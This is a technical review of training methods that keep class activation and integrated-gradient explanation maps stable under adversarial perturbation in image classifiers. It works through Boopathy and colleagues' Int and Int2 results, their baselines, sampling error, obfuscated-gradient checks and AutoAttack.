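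For example, suppose the true class is "cat" and the perturbed image has logits of 2 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "bird". The softmax probabilities are 0.260, 0.705 and 0.035. If the three maps have moved by ℓ1 distances of 3, 4 and 1, the target-free discrepancy is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 3 + \tfrac12(0.705\cdot 4 + 0.035\cdot 1) \approx 2.93$$

With "dog" as the known target, the two-class discrepancy would be (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The new measure is lower mainly because the weights of the wrong classes add up to only 0.74. Dividing each weight by that total would raise the result to 3.43.

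A classifier with only two classes doesn't need the substitute, because the target can only be the other class. *Interpretability Aware Model Training to Improve Robustness against Out-of-Distribution Magnetic Resonance Images* (2021) uses the two-class discrepancy directly to train a network that classifies brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. However, it computes the maps with Grad-CAM, which does not always satisfy completeness, so the lower bound may not hold for them.

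### What the weighting costs

The weights also weaken the lower bound. Write $\Delta_c$ for the ℓ1 distance that the map of class $c$ moves, and suppose an attack changes the prediction from $y$ to $y'$. Dropping the terms for all other classes can only lower the measure, and so can multiplying $\Delta_y$ by a probability:

$$2\tilde D(x,x') \ \ge\ \Delta_y + p_{y'}(x')\,\Delta_{y'} \ \ge\ p_{y'}(x')\,(\Delta_y+\Delta_{y'})$$

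For complete maps, the two distances add up to at least the margin, so

$$\tilde D(x,x') \ge \tfrac12\,p_{y'}(x')\,\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

This is the earlier bound multiplied by the softmax weight of the target class. An attack that gives the target a probability of 0.98 leaves the bound almost unchanged. If the target is only slightly more probable than the true class, the weight is at most about 0.5, which reduces the bound by about half or more. With $C$ classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least $1/C$, so the weight is at least 0.1 for ten classes.

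The target-free discrepancy also treats the two classes unequally. In the earlier example with logits of 6 and 1, an attacker could raise the target class's logit to 6.1 or lower the original class's logit to 0.9, and the minimum two-class discrepancy was 2.55 either way. If these are the only two classes, the target's probability is 0.525 after either attack. The minimum target-free discrepancy is still 2.55 if the attacker lowers the original class's logit, but only 0.525 × 5.1/2 = 1.34 if the attacker raises the target's.

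When a perturbation does not fool the classifier, the other classes may contribute little to the measure. If the perturbed logits in the cat example were 5, 2 and 0, "dog" would have a weight of 0.047, and a movement of 4 in its map would add only 0.09 to the measure.

### One training step of Int and Int2

The training objective adds the target-free discrepancy, weighted by $\gamma$, to the ordinary classification loss on the clean image:

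$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\gamma\,\tilde D(x,x')\Big]$$

The two methods differ in how they choose the perturbed image $x'$. Int looks for the perturbation that moves the maps most:

$$x' = x+\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\tilde D(x,x+\delta)$$

Int2 looks for the perturbation that raises the classification loss most, as adversarial training does:

$$x' = x+\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

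For each batch of images, Int carries out these steps:

1. Run the network on the clean images and store the CAM for every class.
2. Perturb the images, run the network again, and compute $\tilde D$ from the new CAMs and probabilities.
3. Run PGD on the pixels to raise $\tilde D$, recomputing the CAMs and probabilities at every step.
4. Add the clean images' classification loss to $\gamma\tilde D$ for the final perturbed images, and update the network's parameters to lower the sum.

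The search in step 3 has to start away from the clean image. At the clean image every map difference is zero, and software normally sets the gradient of an absolute value to zero there, so PGD would not move.

Int2 replaces the search with an ordinary PGD attack on the classification loss and computes $\tilde D$ only once, after the attack. For the same network and budget, the resulting discrepancy can't exceed the true maximum that Int searches for. But the attack optimizes its perturbations to cause a wrong prediction, and when they succeed, the wrong class gets a large weight.

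Int's search can also raise $\tilde D$ by shifting probability to a wrong class whose map has moved, since this increases that class's weight. Raising $\tilde D$ can therefore favor changing the prediction, so the two searches overlap more than their definitions imply.

In both methods, the parameter update treats $x'$ as fixed, although new parameters would lead the search to a different image. This matters little for Int if the search has found the maximum, because small shifts in $x'$ around a maximum barely change the discrepancy. Int2's perturbation maximises a different quantity, so its update leaves out a real effect of the shift on the discrepancy. Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge this omission and simply alternate between the attack and the update.

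Suppose that in one training step, the clean logits in the cat example are 5, 2 and 0, and the search ends at the perturbed image with logits of 2, 3 and 0. The clean classification loss is 0.055. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.029, so the sum is 0.084. Adversarial training would instead use the classification loss on the perturbed image, which is 1.35. In Int and Int2, only the small penalty trains the classifier to resist the perturbation.

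Int-Adv and Int2-Adv combine the penalty with the adversarial loss, which is the classification loss on images perturbed to increase that loss. Int-Adv requires two perturbations of each image, one for the classification loss and one for the discrepancy, while Int2-Adv can use a single perturbation for both. Comparing Int with Int-Adv, and Int2 with Int2-Adv, indicates how much the penalty achieves on its own. Another version, Int-one-class, drops the sum over the other classes to test whether those classes matter.

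### The penalty weight and the perturbation schedule

The weight $\gamma$ controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and stable maps. At $\gamma = 0$, Int is ordinary training. Boopathy and colleagues varied $\gamma$ for Int on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, adversarial accuracy stopped rising at $\gamma = 0.01$. Above that value it fell slightly, and clean accuracy continued to fall. On CIFAR-10, with a training budget of 6/255, raising $\gamma$ from 0.005 to 0.01 increased adversarial accuracy by 13.0 percentage points and reduced clean accuracy by 5.5 points.

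They used 0.01 in all their main experiments, including those on a larger network and on Restricted ImageNet. They chose this value using accuracies measured on test images, which may make the final results look slightly better than they would on new images.

The value can be this small because the penalty adds up the changes in all the cells of a map, and a successful attack can change the maps a lot. Multiplying the median discrepancy of 9.82 reported earlier for MNIST by 0.01 gives about 0.1, roughly the classification loss of an image whose true class has a probability of 0.9. The right value also depends on how the software computes a CAM. If a program doesn't divide by the number of cells, $\gamma$ would have to be smaller by that factor to give the same penalty.

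The budget starts at zero, so the penalty is also zero. After a fixed number of ordinary training steps, the budget rises linearly until training ends. Boopathy and colleagues did this to keep training stable and clean accuracy relatively high. The table gives their settings.

| Dataset | Final budget | PGD steps | PGD step size | Training steps before the budget rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 2,000 |
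| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 5,000 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.003 | 7 | 0.1 | 5,000 |

Under this schedule, perturbations reach their full size only at the very end of training. On MNIST, the budget is 0.15 halfway through the rise. For the Alzheimer's classifier, the budget instead rose over 2,000 steps, and training then continued at the full budget until a check on the validation loss stopped it.

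The step size for Restricted ImageNet is more than 30 times the budget. If the step size isn't a misprint, each step moves almost every pixel to one end of its permitted range, and the search skips the values in between.

### Why the trained network has no certificate

An attack within the perturbation budget cannot succeed if the largest discrepancy that any such perturbation can cause is small enough. Training does not guarantee this, because PGD finds only the largest discrepancy along its own path. Suppose an image has a margin of at least 5 over each of nine other classes. Every successful attack then has a target-free discrepancy of at least 0.1 × 5/2 = 0.25. If PGD finds at most 0.2, another perturbation could still reach 0.3 and change the prediction. The discrepancy found with Int2 is even less informative, because that search does not try to maximise it. Training also lowers the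 discrepancy only on average over the training images, which guarantees nothing about a particular new image.

A proof would need an upper limit on how far the maps can move, which the ranges that Gu and colleagues calculate for each CAM cell could provide. In the earlier example, a cell with a value of 4 had to stay between 3.625 and 4.25, so it could move by at most 0.375. Adding up these limits over all cells in the original and target classes' maps gives an upper limit on the maps' total movement. If this total limit is below the margin, the classifier cannot switch from the original class to the target class.

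However, the same ranges give a better test that doesn't require measuring the discrepancy. The lower ends for the original class add up to its lowest possible logit, and the upper ends for the target class add up to its highest. If the first sum is greater than the second, the switch is impossible. This test succeeds whenever the one based on movement does, and sometimes when that one fails.

### The cost of CAM and of integrated gradients

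CAM suits this kind of training because it multiplies the last layer's weights by feature maps that the network computes anyway. One forward pass gives the CAMs for all classes, and one backward pass gives the gradient of the discrepancy. Each PGD step in Int therefore takes about as much computation as a step of adversarial training.

That still takes much more computation than ordinary training, which needs one forward and one backward pass per batch. With 40 PGD steps and one update, Int needs about 41 of each per batch on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with 10 PGD steps, it needs about 11 of each.

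IG takes more computation because its map is built from gradients, and the program has to differentiate those gradients to find how a change in the pixels or parameters would alter the map. For example, if a network with one input $x$ and one parameter $\theta$ has the logit $\theta x^2$, its gradient with respect to the input is $2\theta x$. Changing $\theta$ to make that gradient more stable requires the derivative of $2\theta x$ with respect to $\theta$, which is a second derivative of the logit. Chen and colleagues penalise changes in IG during training, so they need second derivatives both to search for the perturbation and to update the network. They found that training became very unstable in deeper networks and suspected that the second derivatives were the cause.

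Even one gradient of this kind slows training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer with a penalty on the size of the plain input gradient. Training took about four times as long as without the penalty. IG needs such a gradient at every point on its path, and a PGD search repeats the whole calculation at every step.

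Boopathy and colleagues compared training times on a small MNIST network, using an ordinary processor. The IG-based methods took at least four times as long per epoch (one pass through the training data) as Int, even with 5 points on the path instead of the 10 that Chen and colleagues used. Boopathy and colleagues left out the IG-based methods for the larger network used on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet because they would have taken too long to compute.

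These methods also compute IG only for the classification loss. An IG version of the target-free discrepancy would need separate gradients for every class, so it would require considerably more computation on a ten-class dataset.

### Lowering the penalty by shrinking the logits

A network can lower the penalty without becoming more robust. If its last layer has no bias, scaling down that layer's weights shrinks the discrepancy without changing any predictions. In the cat example, halving those weights lowers the target-free discrepancy by slightly more than half, because smaller logits also give the wrong classes less weight.

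The classification loss, by contrast, favors larger logits because they make correct predictions more confident. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) prove in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* that if a network is flexible enough to fit every training image, the usual classification loss has no minimum at finite logits. The discrepancy penalty can therefore limit how large the logits grow.

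Each row of the next table multiplies all the logits and maps in the cat example by a single factor, with $\gamma = 0.01$. In the row with a factor of 1, the clean logits are 5, 2 and 0, and the perturbed logits are 2, 3 and 0.

| Factor | Clean margin over "dog" | Clean classification loss | Target-free discrepancy | Penalty | Loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.266 | 1.33 | 0.013 | 0.280 |
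| 1 | 3 | 0.055 | 2.93 | 0.029 | 0.084 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.012 | 4.69 | 0.047 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.0001 | 10.21 | 0.102 | 0.102 |

The sum is lowest at a factor of about 1.5, although the perturbation turns "cat" into "dog" in every row. A larger $\gamma$ would favour smaller logits. Once the network has reached the best scale, it can lower the sum further only by changing how its maps respond to the perturbation, which may make it more robust. A lower discrepancy during training could therefore come from rescaling the logits or from changing how the maps respond. Dividing the two-class discrepancy by the margin removes the effect of scale. The result is 1.17 in every row, and it falls only if the maps move less relative to the margin.

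Some defences deliberately shrink the logits, such as logit squeezing, which penalises their squares. But Kanai and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that small logits were not enough. When they passed the logits through a function that limits their size, the networks remained vulnerable if the function's inputs were large.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) reports that logit squeezing can make attacks such as PGD fail without making the network robust, because it distorts the loss that PGD is meant to maximise. PGD with default settings can then overestimate the network's adversarial accuracy. The paper recommends trying many combinations of PGD settings and restarting from many random points. Networks trained on the discrepancy need the same tests, since their penalty also favours smaller logits.

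## Robustness gains from training on the discrepancy

A network can lower the discrepancy penalty just by shrinking its logits, so a low penalty does not show that the network resists attacks. Boopathy and colleagues tested resistance in 2020 by attacking three types of convolutional network. They trained "Small", which has three convolutional layers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10; "Pool", which has two, on MNIST only; and "WResnet", a deeper residual network, on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The main test was PGD with 200 steps on 200 random test images, so each image counts for half a percentage point.

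### CIFAR-10 on the deeper network

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each version of WResnet classified correctly. Every method except ordinary training used a final training budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial training | 72.0 | 48.5 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| TRADES | 76.5 | 46.0 | 17.0 | 10.0 |
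| Int-one-class | 68.5 | 36.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Int | 73.5 | 48.5 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| Int2 | 69.0 | 46.5 | 29.0 | 22.0 |
| Int-Adv | 66.5 | 51.0 | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| Int2-Adv | 68.0 | 48.5 | 33.5 | 28.5 |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, Int was 27.0% accurate and Int2 29.0%, compared with 17.0% for adversarial training. Int and Int2 don't train on the classification loss of perturbed images, so their robustness came from the penalty alone. The one-class version, which leaves the other classes' maps out of the penalty, did about as badly as ordinary training at this budget, so keeping the true class's map stable was not enough on this network.

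The advantage over adversarial training depends on the size of the attack. At 4/255, Int and adversarial training both scored 48.5%. Adding the adversarial loss raised accuracy at 8/255 by another 5 points for Int and 4.5 for Int2.

### Smaller networks

Adversarial training did better than Int on all the smaller networks when the attack used the full training budget (0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10).

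| Training method | MNIST, Small | MNIST, Pool | CIFAR-10, Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.0 | 53.5 | 28.5 |
| Int-one-class | 12.5 | 13.0 | 26.5 or 21.5 |
| Int | 79.0 | 39.0 | 21.5 or 23.0 |
| Int2 | 84.5 | 51.0 | 26.0 |
| Int2-Adv | 84.0 | 70.5 | 29.5 |

Int2 came closer to adversarial training than Int did, but both trailed it in every column. Combining the penalty with the adversarial loss beat adversarial training by 17 points on Pool but was 5 points worse on the small MNIST network.

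Two cells have alternative figures because Boopathy and colleagues label the rows for the small CIFAR-10 network differently in different tables. One network, whose accuracy falls to 0% at 6/255, is labelled Int-Adv in the 200-step results, but the matching row in the 10-step results is labelled IG-Norm, which is Chen and colleagues' IG-based method without an adversarial loss. The 10-step labels are more plausible because, in a separate test of the small CIFAR-10 network with three other attacks, IG-Norm scored 0% on all three and Int-Adv scored between 23.5% and 34%. With the 10-step labels, Int's figure is 23.0% and the one-class figure is 21.5%. Under either labelling, Int is behind adversarial training and has no clear advantage over the one-class version.

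### Attacks larger than the training budget

Int and Int2 had their largest leads over adversarial training when the attacker exceeded the budget used in training.

| Training method | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.35 | MNIST, 0.4 | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, 2/255 | Restricted ImageNet, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 79.0 | 45.5 | 7.0 |
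| Int | 79.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 66.0 | 57.0 | 28.0 |
| Int2 | 84.5 | 55.5 | 38.5 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 26.5 |

On the small MNIST network, accuracy with adversarial training fell from 89% to 1% when the attack budget rose from 0.3 to 0.35. Mądry and colleagues saw a similar drop on their own MNIST network, whose first layer had learned to set pixels to one of two values depending on a threshold. They suggested that the thresholds suited only the exact training budget. Int2 degraded much more slowly, which is useful to a defender who cannot predict the size of an attack. But a defender who expected attacks of 0.35 would train at that budget, and the table does not include adversarial training at 0.35.

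All the Restricted ImageNet results are for attacks larger than the training budget. Boopathy and colleagues trained these networks at 0.003, less than 1/255. The smallest attack they tested, 2/255, was about 2.6 times that size, and the attack at 8/255 was more than ten times. Int's clean accuracy was also 13 points lower than that of adversarial training. Training the baseline at a larger budget would probably also have increased its robustness and lowered its clean accuracy, so these figures don't establish which method offers the better trade-off.

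### Sampling error

With only 200 test images, chance has a noticeable effect on every figure. For a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ random images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 3.1 percentage points for Int's 27% and 2.7 points for adversarial training's 17%. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{3.1^2+2.7^2}$, or 4.1 points. Int's 10-point lead is then 2.4 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18 points. If both networks were tested on the same images, the interval is probably narrower, because images that are hard for one network tend to be hard for the other.

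| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WResnet, 8/255: Int over adversarial training | 10 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 WResnet, 8/255: Int2 over Int | 2 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 WResnet, 8/255: Int over Int-one-class | 20.5 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| MNIST Small, 0.3: adversarial training over Int | 10 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 Small, 8/255: adversarial training over Int (21.5%) | 7 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
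| Restricted ImageNet, 8/255: Int over adversarial training | 21 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

Int's lead on CIFAR-10 is suggestive, but the evidence for adversarial training's lead on MNIST is slightly stronger. On WResnet, the results don't show whether Int or Int2 is better, but the gap between Int and the one-class version is far too large to be explained by the random choice of images.

These errors do not include differences between training runs. Networks trained the same way from different random starting weights can differ in robustness, but Boopathy and colleagues give a single figure for each method. Repeating the attack also changes the result a little. For the same test at 8/255, they report 17.0% for adversarial training in one table and 18.5% in another.

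### Other kinds of attack

Boopathy and colleagues also tested five attacks by Kang and colleagues that differ from the PGD perturbations used in training. The Gabor attack adds a striped texture, the Snow attack adds simulated snowflakes, and the three JPEG attacks alter the image in its compressed form under different limits. The table gives adversarial accuracy in percent for the small CIFAR-10 network.

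| Training method | Gabor | Snow | JPEG ℓ∞ | JPEG ℓ2 | JPEG ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 19.0 | 11.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 23.0 |
| TRADES | 22.0 | 8.5 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 7.0 |
| IG-Norm | 15.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Int | 16.0 | 10.5 | 44.0 | 34.5 | 26.0 |
| Int2 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 44.0 | 36.5 | 29.5 |
| Int2-Adv | 11.0 | 13.5 | 36.0 | 31.5 | 26.0 |

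Int and Int2 clearly beat IG-Norm on the JPEG attacks and roughly match adversarial training. Int2's largest lead over adversarial training, 6.5 points on JPEG ℓ1, is only about 1.5 standard errors. The robustness from the penalty therefore extends to perturbations not generated during training, but no further than the robustness from adversarial training.

### Explanation-only attacks

To test whether the penalty keeps explanation maps stable, Boopathy and colleagues ran explanation-only attacks that change the true class's CAM as much as possible. They computed Kendall's correlation between the clean and perturbed maps, where 1 means the ranking of cells did not change. The MNIST columns use a budget of 0.3 and the others 8/255.

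| Training method | MNIST, Small | MNIST, Pool | CIFAR-10, Small | CIFAR-10, WResnet | Restricted ImageNet, WResnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.09 | 0.48 | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial training | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Int-one-class | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| Int | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Int2 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

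Int2 had more stable maps than adversarial training in all five columns and Int in four, though several of the differences are small. Kendall's correlation does not depend on the scale of the maps, so shrinking the logits alone cannot explain these scores. On WResnet for CIFAR-10, adversarial training had more stable maps than Int under small attacks, with a correlation of 0.91 at 2/255 compared with 0.86 for Int.

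I would expect Int to have some advantage, because the attack changes the same CAMs that the penalty keeps stable. Other explainers, which these results do not include, would be a harder test. Adversarial training also stabilised the CAMs considerably without using them in its loss. On the small CIFAR-10 network, Int had more stable CAMs than adversarial training but lower adversarial accuracy.

### Checks for obfuscated gradients

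A defence has obfuscated gradients if it makes the gradient a poor guide for an attacker without removing the harmful perturbations. PGD then fails and reports a high accuracy, but an attack that searches differently still succeeds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs of the problem:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
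- Attacks without access to the network's parameters do better than attacks with access.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds harmful perturbations that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Boopathy and colleagues checked the first and the last. Accuracy fell as the budget grew and as the number of steps rose. For Int on WResnet at 8/255, accuracy was 62.0% after one step, 31.0% after ten and 27.5% after 100 or 200. They concluded that obfuscated gradients were not the reason for the high accuracy.

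The check on the number of steps is weaker than it looks, because the one-step attack seems to have used only a fraction of the budget. On the small MNIST network with ordinary training, one step at a budget of 0.3 left accuracy at 99.0%. Mądry and colleagues reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 6.4% with a single step of the full 0.3. For Pool, the accuracy after ten steps was the same at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for every training method. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.1, which would explain this. A one-step attack that can't reach the edge of the budget will lower accuracy less than a 200-step attack even if the gradients are obfuscated.

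The budget check for Int2-Adv on MNIST stopped early, at 0.4, where the classifier was still 62% accurate. At 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. If PGD left the accuracy well above 10% at that budget, it would clearly be missing harmful perturbations. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a fuller check of another defence, covering all five signs. Its accuracy fell from 43.65% to 0% as the budget rose from 8/255 to 64/255.

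PGD also seems to have missed some perturbations of undefended networks. On WResnet with ordinary training, CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed at 6.0% for budgets from 6/255 to 10/255. On Restricted ImageNet, accuracy rose from 3.0% at 6/255 to 4.0% at 8/255. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Unless the test images differed between budgets, the attack at 8/255 missed perturbations that the attack at 6/255 had found.

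A defence can be weak without showing any of the five signs, and Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. An attack that averages the gradient over many random draws defeats it. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports four defences that passed the tests although their published robustness was too high. In these cases the gradient was usable, but one term of the attack's loss dominated it and led the search in a poor direction.

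### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the image by random search without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

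One of the PGD versions replaces the usual classification loss, whose gradient depends on the scale of the logits. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein use a ratio instead:

$$-\frac{f_y(x)-\max_{c\ne y} f_c(x)}{f_{(1)}(x)-f_{(3)}(x)}$$

Here $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 2 and 0 with the first class correct, the ratio is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = −0.6. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss that also does not depend on their scale. This variant is well suited to attacking networks trained on the discrepancy, because their training penalty acts on the scale of the logits.

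Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 networks from published defences. Accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one network, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. The gradient-free Square Attack alone gave a lower accuracy than the published figure on all nine MNIST networks. For one of these, accuracy fell from 64% to 0%. Another of the defences trains a network's input gradients to look like natural images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the published 15.5% to 0.26%, so gradients that look meaningful did not make this network robust.

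Retesting can also reverse a ranking. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) examines several methods that weight some training images more heavily than others. Almost all beat adversarial training under PGD but did worse under the strongest attack. In Croce and Hein's test, the network by Mądry and colleagues lost 3 points. If AutoAttack lowered the adversarially trained WResnet by 3 points and Int by 13, both would be at 14%.

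Boopathy and colleagues could hardly have used AutoAttack as an established test, since Croce and Hein published it at the same conference. But they also reported no gradient-free attack on their networks and no adaptive attack on the predictions. Using more PGD steps does not make up for these missing tests. Croce and Hein found that PGD usually stops making progress after a few steps, so the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

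### A weak baseline

The adversarially trained WResnet, at 17%, was much less robust than published networks trained with the same method. The next table compares CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. Several come from the April 2026 standings of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and training | Attack | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
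|---|---|---|---|
| WResnet, adversarial training | PGD, 200 images | 72.0% | 17.0% |
| WResnet, Int | PGD, 200 images | 73.5% | 27.0% |
| WResnet, Int2 | PGD, 200 images | 69.0% | 29.0% |
| Small, adversarial training | PGD, 200 images | 50.5% | 28.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues, narrow network | PGD | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues, wide network | AutoAttack | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Five-layer network trained for provable robustness | AutoAttack | 44.7% | 32.6% |
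| Top entry on RobustBench | AutoAttack | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Even Int2's 29% is well below the 44% that Mądry and colleagues achieved with plain adversarial training. The five-layer network is also more robust than Int and Int2, although its clean accuracy is much lower. Most of its robustness, 32.2%, is proven. The top entry used a very large network and 300 million extra synthetic training images, so it shows the field's progress rather than what WResnet could have achieved.

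WResnet is narrow despite its name. Its layers have 16 to 64 filters, a tenth as many as most layers of the wide network by Mądry and colleagues. But their narrow network appears to have the same numbers of filters as WResnet and still reached 43.7%, so WResnet's width does not explain the 17%.

WResnet was probably trained less effectively. With ordinary training, its clean accuracy was only 76.5%, against 92.7% for the narrow network by Mądry and colleagues. The training schedule may also have weakened the baseline. The perturbation budget reached 8/255 only at the end, so the network trained mostly on smaller perturbations. This fits its results, which equal Int's at 4/255 but are worse at 8/255. As with the larger attacks on MNIST, an attack of 8/255 may have exceeded the budget the network had effectively learned to resist. Int did better under the same schedule, but this doesn't show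 that it would beat adversarial training with a better schedule.

Boopathy and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the three-layer network more robust at 8/255 than WResnet (28.5% against 17.0%), although a deeper network would normally gain more from the method. The TRADES baseline was also weakened, because they set its penalty weight to 1. In the original TRADES experiments on CIFAR-10, a weight of 5 gave an adversarial accuracy of 50.6%, and the TRADES network on RobustBench scores 53.1% under AutoAttack at nearly the same budget.

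### Later work

Int is not in the RobustBench ranking for this budget. No one seems to have independently replicated the 2020 results or used Int as a baseline in a later paper. Related training methods have continued to appear, including *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), which adds an explanation term to adversarial training. Standards for testing them have also risen. For example, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results under AutoAttack at four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

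Boopathy and colleagues released their code, so other researchers could run the same test on Int. For a fair comparison, they would train a network with Int and with adversarial training, several times each, using a network on which adversarial training reaches its published accuracy. They would then attack all the trained networks with AutoAttack on the full set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With that many images, the standard error of a difference like the one between 27% and 17% would fall from 4.1 percentage points to about 0.6.

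## Other training losses that keep explanations stable

Int and Int2 keep CAMs stable, but a training loss can penalise changes in any differentiable explanation map. Researchers have built such losses for IG and Grad-CAM, using other measures of change and other ways of choosing the perturbed image.

### Robust attribution regularization

In 2019, Chen and colleagues proposed a loss that uses the same kind of IG map as the bound in the ADV² paper, with the clean image $x$ as the baseline and the perturbed image $x'$ as the end point. This map explains the classification loss $L$ instead of a class probability, so its entries add up to the rise in loss:

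$$\sum_i [I_L(x,x')]_i = L(x',y)-L(x,y)$$

The training objective adds a penalty on the size of this map:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} s\big(I_L(x,x')\big)\Big]$$

The size function $s$ turns the map into a single number. IG-NORM, the simplest version, uses the ℓ1 norm.

If $s$ adds up the entries with their signs and $\lambda$ is 1, the objective becomes that of adversarial training, because the clean loss cancels:

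$$L(x,y)+\max_{x'}\big[L(x',y)-L(x,y)\big]=\max_{x'}L(x',y)$$

Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives some control over explanations, but that it can be weak. For example, if a perturbation raises the loss by 3 through one pixel and lowers it by 2.9 through another, the changes sum to 0.1, so adversarial training hardly penalises them, although their ℓ1 norm is 5.9. For a single-layer network with two classes, Chen and colleagues prove that using the sum or the ℓ1 norm as $s$ leads to the same objective.

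The ℓ1 norm is never smaller than the sum, so with $\lambda = 1$ the IG-NORM objective is at least as large as the adversarial loss. A single map is enough because the classification loss depends on the logits of all classes. If an attack succeeds, the true class has a probability of at most ½, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. For an image with a clean loss of 0.055, the map of any successful attack therefore has an ℓ1 norm of at least 0.64.

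In practice, training did not get the norm anywhere near that low. On MNIST it was still between 10 and 20 when training stopped.

A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the ℓ1 norm to the adversarial loss, with a weight $\beta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\{L(x',y)+\beta\,\|I_L(x,x')\|_1\big\}\Big]$$

Chen and colleagues tested both predictions and explanations. Each table cell lists accuracy under a PGD attack, then Kendall's correlation between IG maps before and after an attack on the explanation alone.

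| Dataset | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.5% / 0.24 | 81.4% / 0.28 | 88.2% / 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 73.0% / 0.63 | 66.0% / 0.62 | 70.3% / 0.67 |
| Traffic signs | 83.2% / 0.75 | 75.2% / 0.76 | 77.1% / 0.77 |
| Flowers | 41.9% / 0.78 | 24.3% / 0.76 | 47.1% / 0.80 |

IG-SUM-NORM had the most stable maps on every dataset, but adversarial training had higher adversarial accuracy on three of the four. IG-SUM-NORM led by 5 points on the fourth, flowers, but this is weak evidence that it is more robust there. All the flower accuracies are multiples of 1/136, which suggests a test set of 136 images. The lead would then be seven images, less than one standard error.

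### Adding the most likely wrong class

Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, added a loss term that uses the class with the second-highest probability. For the perturbed image, this term rewards an IG map that concentrates on a few pixels for the true class and one that spreads evenly over the image for the second class. They reasoned that an object usually fills only a small part of an image.

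The term uses two classes, but unlike the two-class discrepancy, it does not compare the rival class's map with its clean version. Adding the same amount to every pixel of the rival class's map would raise that class's score without changing the term.

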